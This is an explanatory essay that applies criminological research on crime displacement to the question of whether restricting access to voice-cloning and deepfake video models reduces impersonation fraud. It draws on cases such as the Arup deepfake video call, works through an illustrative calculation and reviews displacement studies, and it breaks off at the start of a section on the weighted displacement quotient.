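# Does restricting access to voice and video generation models reduce fraud or displace it?

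## What does it mean to restrict a model, and what does it mean to displace a fraud?

Impersonation fraud means obtaining money or information by pretending to be a particular person or an official body. Fraudsters have long done this by letter, telephone and email. Recently they have also begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) software that copies a person's voice or face. Some of the companies that make this software limit who may use it, partly to keep it from fraudsters. Whether such limits reduce fraud depends on what fraudsters do next. They may find another tool, go back to an older trick or pick a different victim. Criminologists call such shifts displacement and have studied them since the 1970s, mostly in burglary, car theft and street crime.

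In July 2025, Sharon Brightwell of Dover, Florida, answered the phone and heard a sobbing voice that she took for her daughter's. The caller said she had hit a pregnant woman while texting and driving. A man posing as the daughter's lawyer then asked for $15,000 in cash for bail and told Brightwell not to tell the bank what it was for, according to WFLA's *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice* (2025). She put the cash in a box and gave it to a driver who came to her house. She then got a second call demanding another $30,000. The fraud was discovered only when a family friend called with her real daughter on the line.

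The family believes the callers copied the daughter's voice from videos on social media. This is a reasonable guess, but when FOX 13 News published *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*, the detectives on the case had not publicly confirmed any use of AI. A good actress might also have fooled a frightened mother without it.

The use of AI is much better established in the second case. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, received an email that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in the United Kingdom. He was suspicious at first, but then he joined a video meeting with what appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues. Over the following days he made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, or about US$25.6 million. He discovered the fraud when he checked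 with head office. "Fake voices and images were used," an Arup spokesperson told Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, gives the police account without naming the company. The police believe the fraudsters had made the meeting in advance from public clips of the finance chief, so nobody in it could answer questions. The fraudsters ended it on a pretext and sent the rest of their instructions by instant message. Losses this large are rare, and few cases of any size were recorded. Hong Kong police received three fraud reports involving AI fakes between January and November 2024, according to a later government count.

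### The stages of an impersonation fraud

Criminologists often describe a crime as a sequence of steps, called a crime script, because each step is a chance to interrupt the offender. Leclerc and Morgenthaler (2023), in *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts*, reviewed 19 crime script studies. Across phishing, phone scams, romance scams and other frauds, they found the same elements: communication with the victim, recruited helpers, and money mules, who let criminals move stolen money through their bank accounts. The script for an impersonation fraud has five stages: choosing a victim, making contact, being believed, getting the payment and moving the money.

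Fraudsters can choose victims almost at random. Choi, Lee and Chun (2017), in *Voice phishing fraud and its modus operandi*, reconstructed Korean telephone fraud from 182 case files, 229 internet posts and interviews with 20 detectives. The gangs recruited telemarketers, wrote scripts for them and had them call large numbers of people. A cloned voice is poorly suited to this kind of mass calling, because a copy of one person's voice is useful only against people who know that voice. The fraudster has the extra work of finding a speaker with recordings online, and then a relative or colleague of that speaker who has money and a reachable phone number.

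Making contact takes a phone line, an email account or a messaging app. None of these requires a voice or video model, and neither does faking the number that appears on the victim's screen. (Reports of the Brightwell call differ on this detail. WFLA has the number looking like her daughter's, while in the FOX 13 News account the caller explained an unfamiliar number by saying the authorities had taken her phone.)

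Synthetic voices and faces matter most when fraudsters are trying to be believed, but fraudsters also use much older techniques at that stage. The Federal Reserve's *How Scams Occur* describes criminals who build trust through emotional pleas, fear, urgency and posed authority, and Brightwell's callers used all of them. The cloned voice added a familiar identity. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor interviewed in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), has found that people drop their defences when a voice resembles one they know. The Arup fraudsters also benefited from office hierarchy. In The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, police inspector Tyler Chan pointed out that subordinates generally do not interrupt their supervisors, and that fraudsters claim to be busy and leave the meeting as soon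 as they have given their orders. This makes a supervisor easy to fake with a recording.

To get the payment, a fraudster mostly gives the victim instructions on what to withdraw, what to say at the bank and which account to use. A synthetic face can help directly when the obstacle is an identity check. In August 2023 Hong Kong police arrested nine people over a scheme to borrow HK$200,000 from online lenders. The group allegedly combined stolen identities with a face-swapping program, according to the Hong Kong government reply.

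Generated media doesn't help with the last stage of a fraud, moving the money. Brightwell's callers sent a driver to collect it. The Arup fraudsters had five local bank accounts ready. In May 2026, callers convinced Deborah Del Mastro, a California mother, that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter, and she wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations over five hours, as Arshad recounts.

A gang that loses its voice-cloning tool loses one way of convincing victims but keeps its callers, scripts, couriers and accounts. Because it has already paid for these, it has a strong reason to look for a substitute. But if no substitute persuades anyone, the rest of the operation earns nothing.

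### What the software needs and what it produces

Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to generate new speech that sounds like them. In some systems, the user supplies the recording and types the words to be spoken. Others convert the user's own speech, keeping the words, pauses and sobs but changing the voice. Arshad reports that in tests by the security company McAfee, three seconds of speech were enough to produce a clone with an 85% match to the original. McAfee sells protection against scams, and a match score doesn't measure whether a clone would fool a parent on the phone. Still, the result suggests that a single holiday video could supply enough material.

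Face swap software replaces one person's face with another's in video. It needs images or footage of the target and a video of someone else, whose movements the target's face will follow. Some versions work during a live call. The Arup fraudsters apparently did not need a live version. According to China Daily (2024), they laid real people's faces over other footage and matched it to prerecorded voices.

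The effect of a restriction depends partly on whether a fake is live or recorded. A recording is finished before it reaches the victim, so its makers can work slowly, discard bad attempts and use any tool that gives one good result. If a company notices the misuse a day later and closes the account, the fraudsters still have their file. To stop this kind of fraud, the company has to check the customer before the software produces anything.

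### Restricted and open-weight models

A voice or video model is, in practice, a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that its developer adjusted through training. Control over the model's use depends on who holds that file.

The owner of a restricted model keeps the model file on its own computers and lets people use it only through its service, under its conditions. A customer uploads a recording, and the owner's machines generate the audio and send it back. Because every request passes through the service, the owner can approve customers one by one, check identity documents, or demand proof that the speaker has consented. It can also keep records that police might later ask for.

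Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where nobody else sees what they type or whose voice they load. The developer can publish a licence that forbids fraud, but a person already committing fraud has little reason to obey it. The developer also cannot recall downloaded copies.

Running a model only as an online service does little by itself to restrict its use. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, assessed six voice-cloning products in March 2025. As Arshad notes, four of them required users only to tick a box stating that they had the legal right to clone the voice, which a fraudster can do too. "Restricted" can therefore mean anything from a formality to a real obstacle, and the effect on fraud should vary accordingly.

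### Displacement and its opposite

Restricting a model is an example of situational crime prevention, which means reducing crime by changing the circumstances that make it easy or rewarding, without trying to change the offenders. The standard objection is that offenders who are as determined as before will get round the obstacle, so crime will not fall at all. Hamilton-Smith, in *Anticipated Consequences*, calls this extreme "total displacement". He contrasts it with the view that many offenders just take easy opportunities, and that some give up, at least for a while, when the effort or risk becomes too great.

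Displacement is the reappearance of a blocked crime in another place, time, method, target or type, or through another offender. Suppose every commercial voice-cloning service began to demand proof of the speaker's consent, and a gang that made calls like the one to Brightwell could no longer use them. The gang could respond in any of these ways:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Place | The gang starts calling families in a country where local services still clone voices without checks. |
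| Time | It stops for some months and resumes when a new service without checks opens. |
| Method | It calls the same kinds of families, but an accomplice plays the sobbing daughter, or the gang runs an open-weight model on its own computer. |
| Target | It gives up on parents and calls junior employees, who have hardly heard their chief executive speak. |
| Type of crime | It abandons impersonation and sells stolen card details. |
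| Offender | It gives up altogether, and a rival gang with better technical skills takes over the distress calls. |

Critics of model restrictions usually have in mind the change of method, which criminologists call tactical displacement. Guerette (2009), however, in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for police, treats a change of offender as replacement and reserves "displacement" for changes that offenders make so that they can continue. The distinction makes no difference to the people who lose money. Hesseling points out in *Displacement* that the forms can also occur together. A gang might, for example, change its software, country and victims in the same week.

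A preventive measure can also reduce crime that it does not directly target. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, named this effect diffusion of benefits. After phone companies in parts of New Jersey introduced Caller-ID, a device that shows the number of an incoming call, annoying calls fell by about 20%, although only 1 to 2% of customers had the device. Callers could not tell which households had it. Clarke and Weisburd distinguish deterrence, in which offenders overestimate their risk of arrest, from discouragement, in which they decide the crime is no longer worth the effort. Either could follow a restriction on voice models. Fraudsters might wrongly assume that every cloning service keeps records for the police, or they might hear that cloning has become a nuisance and never try it.

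### Counting what is left

We can't tell whether a restriction worked just from finding that some fraudsters switched tools. Guerette points out that if a measure prevents 100 crimes in one area and causes 50 more elsewhere, there are still 50 fewer crimes. With fraud, we also need to distinguish attempts from successes. Suppose a gang would have deceived four families by making ten calls with a cloned voice, but without the clone it makes ten calls with an accomplice and deceives one. All ten attempts have moved to another method, but three fewer families have lost money.

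Counting frauds is not enough either, because displacement can be benign, towards less harmful crimes, or malign, towards worse ones. In the two opening cases, Arup lost about 1,700 times as much as Brightwell. A restriction that prevented a thousand frauds the size of hers would save $15 million. But if one of the gangs it stopped then repeated the Arup fraud, there would be 999 fewer frauds and over $10 million more in losses.

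The question is therefore how a restriction changes the total number of successful frauds and the total money lost, across all methods and victims, compared with what would have happened without it. This change is hard to observe. The criminologist Ken Pease, whom Clarke and Weisburd quote, warned that if blocked offenders scatter into many different crimes, each increase is too small to stand out from ordinary variation, and even total displacement would go undetected. If a gang moved from voice cloning to card theft, fake investments and romance scams, the statistics would look about the same as if it had stopped offending.

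## When does taking away a tool prevent a crime?

Crime statistics may not show what blocked fraudsters do next, so we have to infer it from what is known about how offenders choose. Situational crime prevention grew out of British government research in the 1960s and 1970s on how well probation hostels and training schools reformed young offenders. *Situational Crime Prevention* (Clarke, 1997) recounts that whether a boy ran away or reoffended while he lived there seemed to depend more on how the institution was run than on his personality or background. Ronald Clarke, one of the researchers, and his colleagues reasoned that if managers could prevent misbehaviour by changing how a hostel was run, shops, phone companies and car makers might be able to prevent everyday crime in a similar way.

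### Tools in the theory

Clarke defines situational measures as ones that target a highly specific kind of crime, change its immediate setting in a lasting way, and make it harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable. The target must be highly specific, he argues, because crimes with the same name can work differently. In one British city, burglars who wanted televisions drove to newer suburbs, while burglars who wanted cash or jewellery walked to older houses near the centre. Watching parking places more closely would hinder the drivers but not the walkers. Impersonation fraud varies in the same way. A limit on live face swaps would not have protected Sharon Brightwell, who heard only a voice.

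An influential earlier theory held that a crime needs a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of anyone able to protect it. Clarke proposed adding "crime facilitators", the cars, credit cards, weapons and other tools that particular crimes require. Taking away a tool works best when the crime can't be committed without it. A burglar without a car can't carry off many televisions, but a fraudster without a cloned voice can still pretend to be somebody's daughter. Taking away a tool that helps but isn't essential will prevent only some of the crimes committed with it, even if nobody finds a replacement.

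Clarke and Derek Cornish later sorted the possible measures into *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, a grid with five groups: techniques that increase the effort of crime, increase its risks, reduce its rewards, reduce provocations and remove excuses. "Control tools/weapons" is the fifth technique, in the effort group. Its examples are guns that only their owners can fire, disabling stolen phones, and restricting sales of spray paint to juveniles. Restricting spray paint is the closest match to restricting a voice model, because most buyers are honest and the seller has to screen out the few who aren't. *Modes of Prevention*, a 2026 framework from the Police Foundation, a British think tank, also includes limiting access to tools, as well as to targets, information and skills.

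Restrictions on voice models combine several of the 25 techniques. Identity checks and stored records make customers less anonymous, which raises their risk of arrest. Asking customers to tick a box confirming their right to a voice is one of the techniques that remove excuses, like requiring signatures on customs forms. Clarke explains that he and a colleague added this group to address offences such as tax evasion and theft from employers, which ordinary people commit while telling themselves they are doing no harm. A tick box might stop someone who wants to clone a friend's voice for a prank, but it is less likely to stop a fraudster.

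### How offenders weigh the alternatives

In their rational choice perspective, Clarke and Cornish keep the economic idea that offenders weigh costs against benefits, but do not assume careful calculation. In their account, offenders often decide quickly and on poor information, and want excitement and status as well as money. They also separate the decision to take up a kind of crime, which can take months, from the short decisions within a single offence. A limit on voice cloning could affect both. A gang already using cloned voices would need another way to make tomorrow's calls, while a person who has never committed fraud, but is tempted by how easy the software looks, may never start.

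On this view, a blocked offender moves to another crime only if the alternative is good enough. Clarke thinks few offenders are so driven that they must keep up a certain level of crime however difficult or risky that becomes. The rest may settle for less money or offend less often. In *Understanding Crime Displacement*, Cornish and Clarke (1987) use the term "choice-structuring properties" for the opportunities, costs and benefits of a particular kind of crime, which make it a good or bad substitute for another.

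In the United States in the mid-1980s, for example, thieves who stripped cars for parts preferred European models with good audio equipment. Joyriders took American "muscle" cars, and thieves who planned to sell the whole vehicle mostly took expensive luxury models. A luxury car would not have given joyriders the thrill they wanted. If manufacturers had improved the locks on some muscle cars, Clarke says, the place to look for displacement would have been other muscle cars.

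We can compare a distress call with a cloned voice to its alternatives in the same way. The caller needs a recording of the supposed victim, a relative's phone number, a few minutes with the software, and someone who can talk a frightened person through withdrawing cash. The money comes within hours.

- Moving to a different cloning service leaves all of this unchanged.
- Running an open-weight model takes some technical skill, but only one member of the gang needs it.
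- An accomplice who can cry convincingly has to be roughly the right age and sex, and will still sound only a little like the daughter.
- A romance scam usually requires long, patient messaging before any money arrives.
- Card theft makes no use of the gang's best asset, its callers.

When offenders are blocked, they tend to switch to the places, targets and methods most like their old ones because those changes are easiest, according to *Don't be discouraged by the displacement doomsters*, a police guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. For a scammer who makes fake distress calls, the easiest change is to get a voice model from another supplier.

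Controlling tools has a weakness compared with protecting targets. A thief who meets a better lock has to learn to open it or leave that house alone, but a fraudster turned away by one company can find another and still call the same family. Ekblom and Tilley (2000) argue in *Going equipped* that opportunities are useful only to offenders with the resources to exploit them, so prevention has to consider who has those resources and how they spread. If one voice service demands proof of consent and ten others don't, voice cloning is about as available as before.

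Steering locks show why a safeguard's coverage matters. Britain required them only on new cars, and thieves turned to older ones. Germany required them on every car, and thefts fell immediately and stayed down, as Clarke noted in a 2012 retrospective. No law or agreement puts a similar safeguard on every copy of a voice model that people have already downloaded.

### The objection that offenders adapt

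Geoffrey Barnes traces the belief that displacement is inevitable partly to "hydraulic" theories of crime, which treat the urge to offend as pressure that escapes through another outlet when one is blocked. Other critics pointed to evidence that offenders are mobile, flexible and willing to commit many kinds of crime. Clarke cites a 1976 article by Thomas Reppetto for the forms of displacement available to offenders.

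The hydraulic theory implies that restricting a tool can never reduce crime, but it is a theory about compulsion and fits fraud for profit poorly. Paul Ekblom, a researcher at the Home Office (Britain's interior ministry), supported situational prevention but raised a more serious challenge. In *Gearing Up Against Crime* (1997), he argued that every preventive measure eventually becomes obsolete because offenders study it, find a weakness and teach each other.

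Only a few offenders need any skill. According to police lore, car thieves would rent a new model to look for its faults. On one model with compressed-air central locking, they reportedly found that they could open all the locks by placing a tennis ball with a hole cut in it over a door lock and hitting it. Discovering this took ingenuity, but other thieves could then copy it with just a tennis ball.

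Some tools that defeat security are ordinary products. Ekblom's *Future Imperfect* describes the Gator Grip, a universal spanner sold by mail order. It could turn the oddly shaped bolts that had protected fittings in public buildings, and so defeated a whole prevention strategy. The paper also describes a mathematics student who cracked a satellite television company's security code and spread the procedure on the internet. An open-weight voice model resembles both cases, because its developers release it for honest uses and anyone who learns to misuse it can easily share the method.

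The history of safes better shows how long such a contest can last. Ekblom (1999), in *Can We Make Crime Prevention Adaptive by Learning from Other Evolutionary Struggles?*, compares it to an arms race. Safe makers adopted manganese steel, which resisted drills, but after the First World War thieves got through it with oxyacetylene torches. The makers added layers of copper to carry away the heat, so thieves attacked the locks, sometimes buying a mechanism legally and taking it apart. After the Second World War, drill bits tipped with carbide or diamond briefly made the walls vulnerable again. Tougher laminates and better alarms then left thieves too little time to work. Those who couldn't get expensive electronics and specialist knowledge had to give up.

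The safe-crackers adapted for decades and still lost. Ekblom wants designers to anticipate offenders' next moves and keep changing their defences, and he cites reviews that found displacement to be "at worst only partial". Farrell and Tilley (2017), in *Technology for crime and crime prevention*, go further and credit security technology with much of the large fall in crime in recent decades. That fall would be hard to explain if offenders always caught up.

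These replies are only partly reassuring about voice models. Each safe-cracker needed his own equipment and training, whereas with software one capable person can do the difficult work for thousands of others. Clarke expects offenders to test new defences where the stakes are high, and sometimes to succeed. An organised gang that has already paid for callers and couriers is likely to try. Clarke's account seems more convincing for lone amateurs, who may have no one to show them how to get round the defences.

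### A calculation

Everyone in this dispute can accept that some blocked offenders find a workaround and others don't. They disagree about the proportions, which the example below illustrates with invented values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Attempts at impersonation fraud in a year, by any method | 100,000 |
| a | Share of attempts that use the tool, such as a cloned voice | 0.10 |
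| d | Share of those attempts for which a restriction denies the tool | 0.5 |
| s | Share of the denied that get the tool from another source | 0.6 |
| o | Share of the denied that go on without the tool | 0.3 |
| g | Share of the denied that give up | 0.1 |
| p1 | Chance that an attempt with the tool succeeds | 2% |
| p0 | Chance that an attempt without the tool succeeds | 1.2% |

The shares s, o and g add up to 1, because every denied attempt ends in one of those three ways. An attempt that someone abandons would have succeeded with probability p1, so on average abandoning it prevents p1 frauds. An attempt that goes on without the tool succeeds with probability p0 instead of p1, which prevents p1 − p0. An attempt with a tool from elsewhere prevents nothing. Putting these together:

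**Frauds prevented = N × a × d × [g × p1 + o × (p1 − p0)]**

Without any restriction, the 10,000 attempts that use the tool produce 200 successful frauds. The other 90,000 produce 1,080, for a total of 1,280. The restriction then denies the tool to 5,000 attempts:

- In 3,000 of them the fraudsters get the tool elsewhere. As before, 60 succeed.
- In 1,500 they go on without it. Now 18 succeed instead of 30, which prevents 12 frauds.
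- In 500 they give up, which prevents 10 frauds.

The restriction prevents 22 frauds out of 1,280, or 1.7%. The company that imposed it might see 5,000 blocked misuses in its records and call the policy a great success. That figure would be an accurate count of refusals, but it wouldn't measure how many frauds the policy prevented.

If everyone who was denied the tool gave up, the restriction would prevent 100 of the 1,280 frauds, or 7.8%. If they all carried on without it, the restriction would prevent 40, or 3.1%. A perfect restriction, which denied the tool to all its users and made them all quit, would prevent only 200, or 15.6%, because the other 1,080 frauds never involved the tool.

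The formula can also be rearranged:

**Frauds prevented = N × a × d × [(1 − s) × (p1 − p0) + g × p0]**

In this version, fraudsters who can't find another source for the tool lose its advantage on every attempt, here 0.8 percentage points. Abandoned attempts also lose the 1.2% chance of success they would have had without the tool. If no one can find another source, s is zero and the restriction removes the tool's whole advantage. If everyone can, s is 1, no one gives up, and the restriction prevents no fraud. If the tool doesn't improve the odds, the restriction prevents fraud only when fraudsters give up.

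Restricting a tool prevents more fraud when the tool is more persuasive. If cloned voices succeeded 4% of the time instead of 2%, the same restriction would prevent 62 of 1,480 frauds, or 4.2%.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula holds the number of attempts fixed, but a tool can change how many a gang makes. If a gang without cloning has time for only half as many, the 1,500 attempts that go on without the tool fall to 750. Nine of those succeed, instead of the 30 that would have succeeded with the tool, and the restriction prevents 31 frauds in all.

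However, a gang that stops cloning voices no longer has to research each family, so it might go back to mass calling. If it made two generic calls for every cloned call it gave up, it would make 3,000 calls and deceive 36 people instead of 30, and the restriction would prevent only four frauds overall. If it made more than about 2.2 generic calls for each cloned one, the restriction would increase fraud.

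Losses per fraud vary too. Suppose victims lose an average of $15,000 when the tool is used and $5,000 when it isn't, so that total losses are $8.4 million. The 10 abandoned frauds save $150,000, and the gangs that go on without the tool take $90,000 instead of $450,000. The total saving is $510,000, or 6.1% of losses, although the restriction prevents only 1.7% of the frauds. But if those gangs switched to company payment fraud and took $30,000 from each of their 18 victims, they would steal $90,000 more than they did with the tool, and the total saving would fall to $60,000, or 0.7%.

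Newcomers can change the result in either direction. Suppose freely available cloning would attract people who couldn't commit fraud without it, and they would make 2,000 extra attempts and succeed in 40. A restriction that kept out half of them would prevent another 20 frauds, for a total of 42 out of 1,320, or 3.2%. But rivals who still had the tool might take over the 500 attempts that others had abandoned. Ten of the 22 frauds originally prevented would then happen after all, leaving 12. Any diffusion of benefits to fraudsters the restriction never reached would raise the number prevented again.

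Finally, Ekblom's objection concerns change over time, and the formula describes only one moment. In the first months after a restriction, the substitutes may be worse than the original. If cloned voices from other sources succeeded 1.6% of the time instead of 2%, the 3,000 attempts that used them would produce 12 fewer frauds, and the restriction would prevent 34. Later, someone might package a good open-weight model so that any fraudster could run it. If s then rose to 0.9, with the rest still splitting three to one between going on and giving up, the restriction would prevent only five or six frauds a year, and honest customers would still have to go through the same checks.

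## How often has crime moved when it was blocked?

The calculation above used invented shares for the fraudsters who find another tool, carry on without one or give up. Criminologists have real figures for other crimes, mostly burglary, street violence and drug dealing. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) collected one of the largest sets of these figures for situational prevention.

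They began with more than 200 evaluations and kept the 102 that allowed some check for displacement or diffusion of benefits. Many allowed several checks, for example on two kinds of crime or two neighbouring areas, which gave 574 observations. Guerette and Bowers found signs of displacement in 26% of them and signs of diffusion in 27%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* sorts 572 of the observations by what might have changed:

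| What might change | Observations | Signs of displacement | Signs of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of crime | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Criminologists often say that benefits spread at least as often as crime moves, which is true of places but not of the other types of displacement combined. Among the 300 observations that don't concern place, displacement appears in 84 (28%) and diffusion of benefits in only 52 (17%). These figures are more relevant here because a limit on voice models would mainly push fraudsters towards other methods and targets. Method has the lowest displacement rate in the table, but that rate is based on only 49 observations.

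These percentages are shares of observations, not of crimes. A project counts as one observation with displacement whether it pushed one burglary into the next street or all of them, so the 26% can't stand in for any of the shares in the calculation. Two reviewers coded each observation only for whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing treats the results as a general guide because many of the evaluations had weak designs and a few reported an effect without giving the data.

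In 13 of the 102 evaluations, Guerette and Bowers could compare the crime that moved with the crime prevented. Where crime had moved to nearby places, the amount was usually smaller than the reduction, so the projects still reduced crime overall. Earlier reviewers had reached similar conclusions with cruder methods. In 1993, John Eck found substantial displacement in only three of 33 studies. A year later, Hesseling found no displacement in 40% of 55 studies and at least some in the rest.

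### Measuring how much crime moved

Researchers can compare the sizes of the two effects using the weighted displacement quotient, which Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson, criminologists at University College London, introduced in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects* (2003). It uses crime counts from before and after the measure in three areas: the protected area (A), the area around it where blocked offenders might go (B), and a control area that the measure should not affect (C).

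**Quotient = (change in B/C) ÷ (change in A/C)**

Dividing by C removes any general trend, because if crime is falling across the whole city, it falls in C too and the ratios stay the same. Suppose crimes in A fall from 100 to 80, crimes in B rise from 50 to 55, and crimes in C stay at 200.

- A/C goes from 0.50 to 0.40, a change of −0.10.
- B/C goes from 0.250 to 0.275, a change of +0.025.
- The quotient is 0.025 ÷ −0.10 = −0.25.

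The protected area had 20 fewer crimes and its surroundings had five more, so a quarter of the reduction was displaced and the measure prevented 15 crimes overall. A quotient of −1 would mean the whole reduction was displaced, and below −1 the measure would have increased crime overall. A positive quotient indicates diffusion, meaning crime also fell in the surroundings, and above +1 it fell more there than in the protected area.

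Guerette works through a real project against crime in rented housing in Lancashire, England. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the project area and from 178 to 157 in the area around it, while they rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The quotient is about +0.26. If crime in the project area and the area around it had changed at the same rate as in the control area, there would have been 131 more crimes, 104 in the project area and 27 around it.

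The quotient shows displacement only if crime fell in A, since otherwise there was no reduction for displacement to offset. Chance variation can also look like displacement. Two yearly counts of about 50 crimes often differ by ten by chance, so the rise from 50 to 55 in the invented example might mean nothing. Bowers and Johnson also pointed out that the result depends on the boundaries and control area the evaluator chooses. Crimes that move beyond B are not counted, which makes the preventive measure look more effective than it was.

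### Police patrols and larger areas

*Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reviews 44 evaluations of extra police work in small areas, such as patrols and crackdowns at known trouble spots. The original researchers had reported displacement to nearby places in 39% of the evaluations and no displacement in 55%. More than half of the evaluations had no control area, however, so Bowers and colleagues based their main analysis on 16 that had counts for the policed area, the nearby area and a control area.

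For each of these, the team calculated an odds ratio, which is the crime count before divided by the count after, adjusted for the change in the control area. A ratio of 1 means that crime changed as it did in the control area. A ratio of 1.25 means that there were 20% fewer crimes than expected from the change in the control area. Some evaluations had several results, for different crimes or neighbouring areas, so the team ran the analysis once with the most favourable results and once with the least favourable.

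| Studies | Policed areas | Surrounding areas |
|---|---|---|
| Most favourable results (16 studies) | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| Least favourable results (15 studies) | 1.15 | 1.04 |
| Randomised trials only (5 studies) | 1.34 | 1.15 |

In the policed areas, crime was between 13% and 28% lower than expected. In the surrounding areas it was between 4% and 12% lower, although the 4% could easily be chance. The randomised trials are the most reliable of the group, because chance decided which areas received the extra policing, and they also point to a small benefit for the surrounding areas. Correcting for unpublished failures, which might have made the averages look too good, reduced the best result for the policed areas from 1.40 to 1.21 but did not turn the benefit for the surrounding areas into a loss.

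These findings may not apply to voice models, for two reasons. First, Bowers and colleagues could not rule out that police had arrested some of the offenders, who then couldn't move elsewhere, whereas someone whose account is closed can open another. Second, they excluded schemes that covered a whole city or region, but a restriction on a voice model usually covers every customer at once.

*Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (Telep, Weisburd and colleagues, 2014) partly filled the second gap by reviewing schemes in medium-sized and large areas. The review found 43 evaluations, all without random assignment, and combined the results of the 20 that allowed it. On average the schemes reduced crime, with no significant displacement or diffusion. This makes it less likely that earlier reviewers missed displaced crime because they looked too close to the protected area.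 The evidence is not strong, though. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades reviews for policymakers, gives both this review and the one by Bowers and colleagues a confidence level of "low".

A newer review by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, collected studies published up to March 2021. Researchers had looked for displacement in 69 of them and found signs of it in 38, or 55%. This is higher than Guerette and Bowers' 26% largely because CREST counted a study if any form of displacement appeared in it, while Guerette and Bowers counted every check separately, including the many that found nothing.

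CREST concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement, because 30 of the 33 studies that measured diffusion found it. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because evaluators check for displacement more often than for diffusion, as Bowers and colleagues had already noted. If some evaluators report on diffusion mainly when they have seen it, we would expect a rate as high as 91%. In absolute numbers, more studies found displacement than diffusion.

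Few studies in the CREST collection found that crime changed in ways other than place, which CREST regards as a gap in the research. Three found a change of method, two among burglars facing better security and one among pirates after ships and sea lanes became better guarded. A study of the port of Rotterdam found a change of offender. After security improved, port employees began helping cocaine traffickers by getting round the checks or passing on information and access cards. Similarly, a customer with an approved account for a restricted voice model could sell access to it.

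### Does this apply to online fraud?

There is little direct evidence. The Dutch crime research institute NSCR, in *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention* (2021), looked for studies that had measured online crime before and after a preventive measure and had a comparable control group. Only experiments with warning banners qualified. In most of these, researchers set up decoy computers, waited for hackers to break in, and showed them randomly chosen messages, such as a warning that someone was watching. They recorded the number of break-ins and repeat break-ins, how long they lasted and how many commands the intruders typed. The banners shortened the intrusions but had mixed effects on how many there were. These measures don't show whether hackers moved to other targets, so a hacker who read the warning and left to attack a different computer would have counted as a success.

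Ho, Ko and Mazerolle, in *Situational Crime Prevention (SCP) techniques to prevent and control cybercrimes*, reviewed 352 articles and found that most of the research used only a few of the 25 techniques. The case for applying the older findings to fraud must therefore rest mostly on how similar fraud offenders and their choices are to those in the older studies.

Some online offenders give up easily. In one experiment described by NSCR, a deterrent message halved visits to a site advertising barely legal pornography. Researchers also observed that attacks meant to overload websites stopped increasing when banners tried to steer young people away from launching them. Someone casually considering cloning a voice might react the same way. Offenders who carry on need time to learn new methods, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, so crime may fall for a while even if they all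 eventually find a substitute. In interviews that Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright published in 1984, only 43% of burglars said they would look for another target after being thwarted.

Blocking a crime can also bring a large net benefit even when offenders change their methods. In a 2004 evaluation, Bowers, Johnson and Alex Hirschfield studied gates that closed off the alleys behind houses. Burglars eventually began entering through the front more often, but burglary still fell substantially. However, the front of a house is a worse place to break in because neighbours and passers-by can see it, while a second cloning service may be just as useful to a fraudster as the first.

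The main reason to doubt that the reviews apply here is that distance matters less online. Crime rarely moves far because offenders know their own area, and travelling elsewhere takes time and adds risk. Online, an offender can find another supplier with a search. Ladegaard notes in *Crime displacement in digital drug markets* that the authorities can wipe out an illegal website, but its owners can quickly rebuild it on a new server. It is also unclear what counts as a neighbouring place online. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) discusses how to define a "cyberplace" and leaves the question to future research.

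National borders matter online, often to the offender's advantage. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *E-crime solutions and crime displacement* gives the example of Onel de Guzman, the alleged source of the "Love Bug" computer virus. Prosecutors in the Philippines couldn't charge him because the country's law against hacking came into force only afterwards. A gang blocked in one country can look for a similar legal gap in another without relocating.

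The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects career criminals and people who offend for money to move more often than opportunists, because they will work to find new targets and learn new skills. Organised fraudsters fit both descriptions. The rates in the reviews come from all sorts of offenders, including teenagers and drunks, so they probably understate how often a fraud gang would move.

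Finally, a move into online fraud is easy to miss. The Center warns that its figures may be too low, and gives internet fraud as an example of a crime offenders could switch to undetected. Changes of method are especially hard to follow. *Collective Displacement of Regional Cryptomarket Vendors*, a study of what happened after the Swedish online drug market Flugsvamp 3.0 closed, lists changes of place, time and tactics but concentrates on the first two. Drug sellers at least have to advertise, whereas a fraudster can change software without telling anyone, and the victim hears a convincing voice either way.

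On balance, the reviews are good evidence against the claim that blocked offenders always find another way, and that claim is no more plausible for amateurs online than for amateurs on the street. But the reviews are poor evidence that organised fraudsters would move as rarely as burglars do. A gang that already has callers and couriers can switch to a substitute with almost no effort, so it is safer to assume a high rate of displacement for such groups.

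### A, B and C for a voice model

To use the quotient on a restricted model, an evaluator has to replace areas with methods. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* allows this for any form of displacement, as long as B is a logical destination for the blocked crime and neither the measure nor the displaced crime reaches C.

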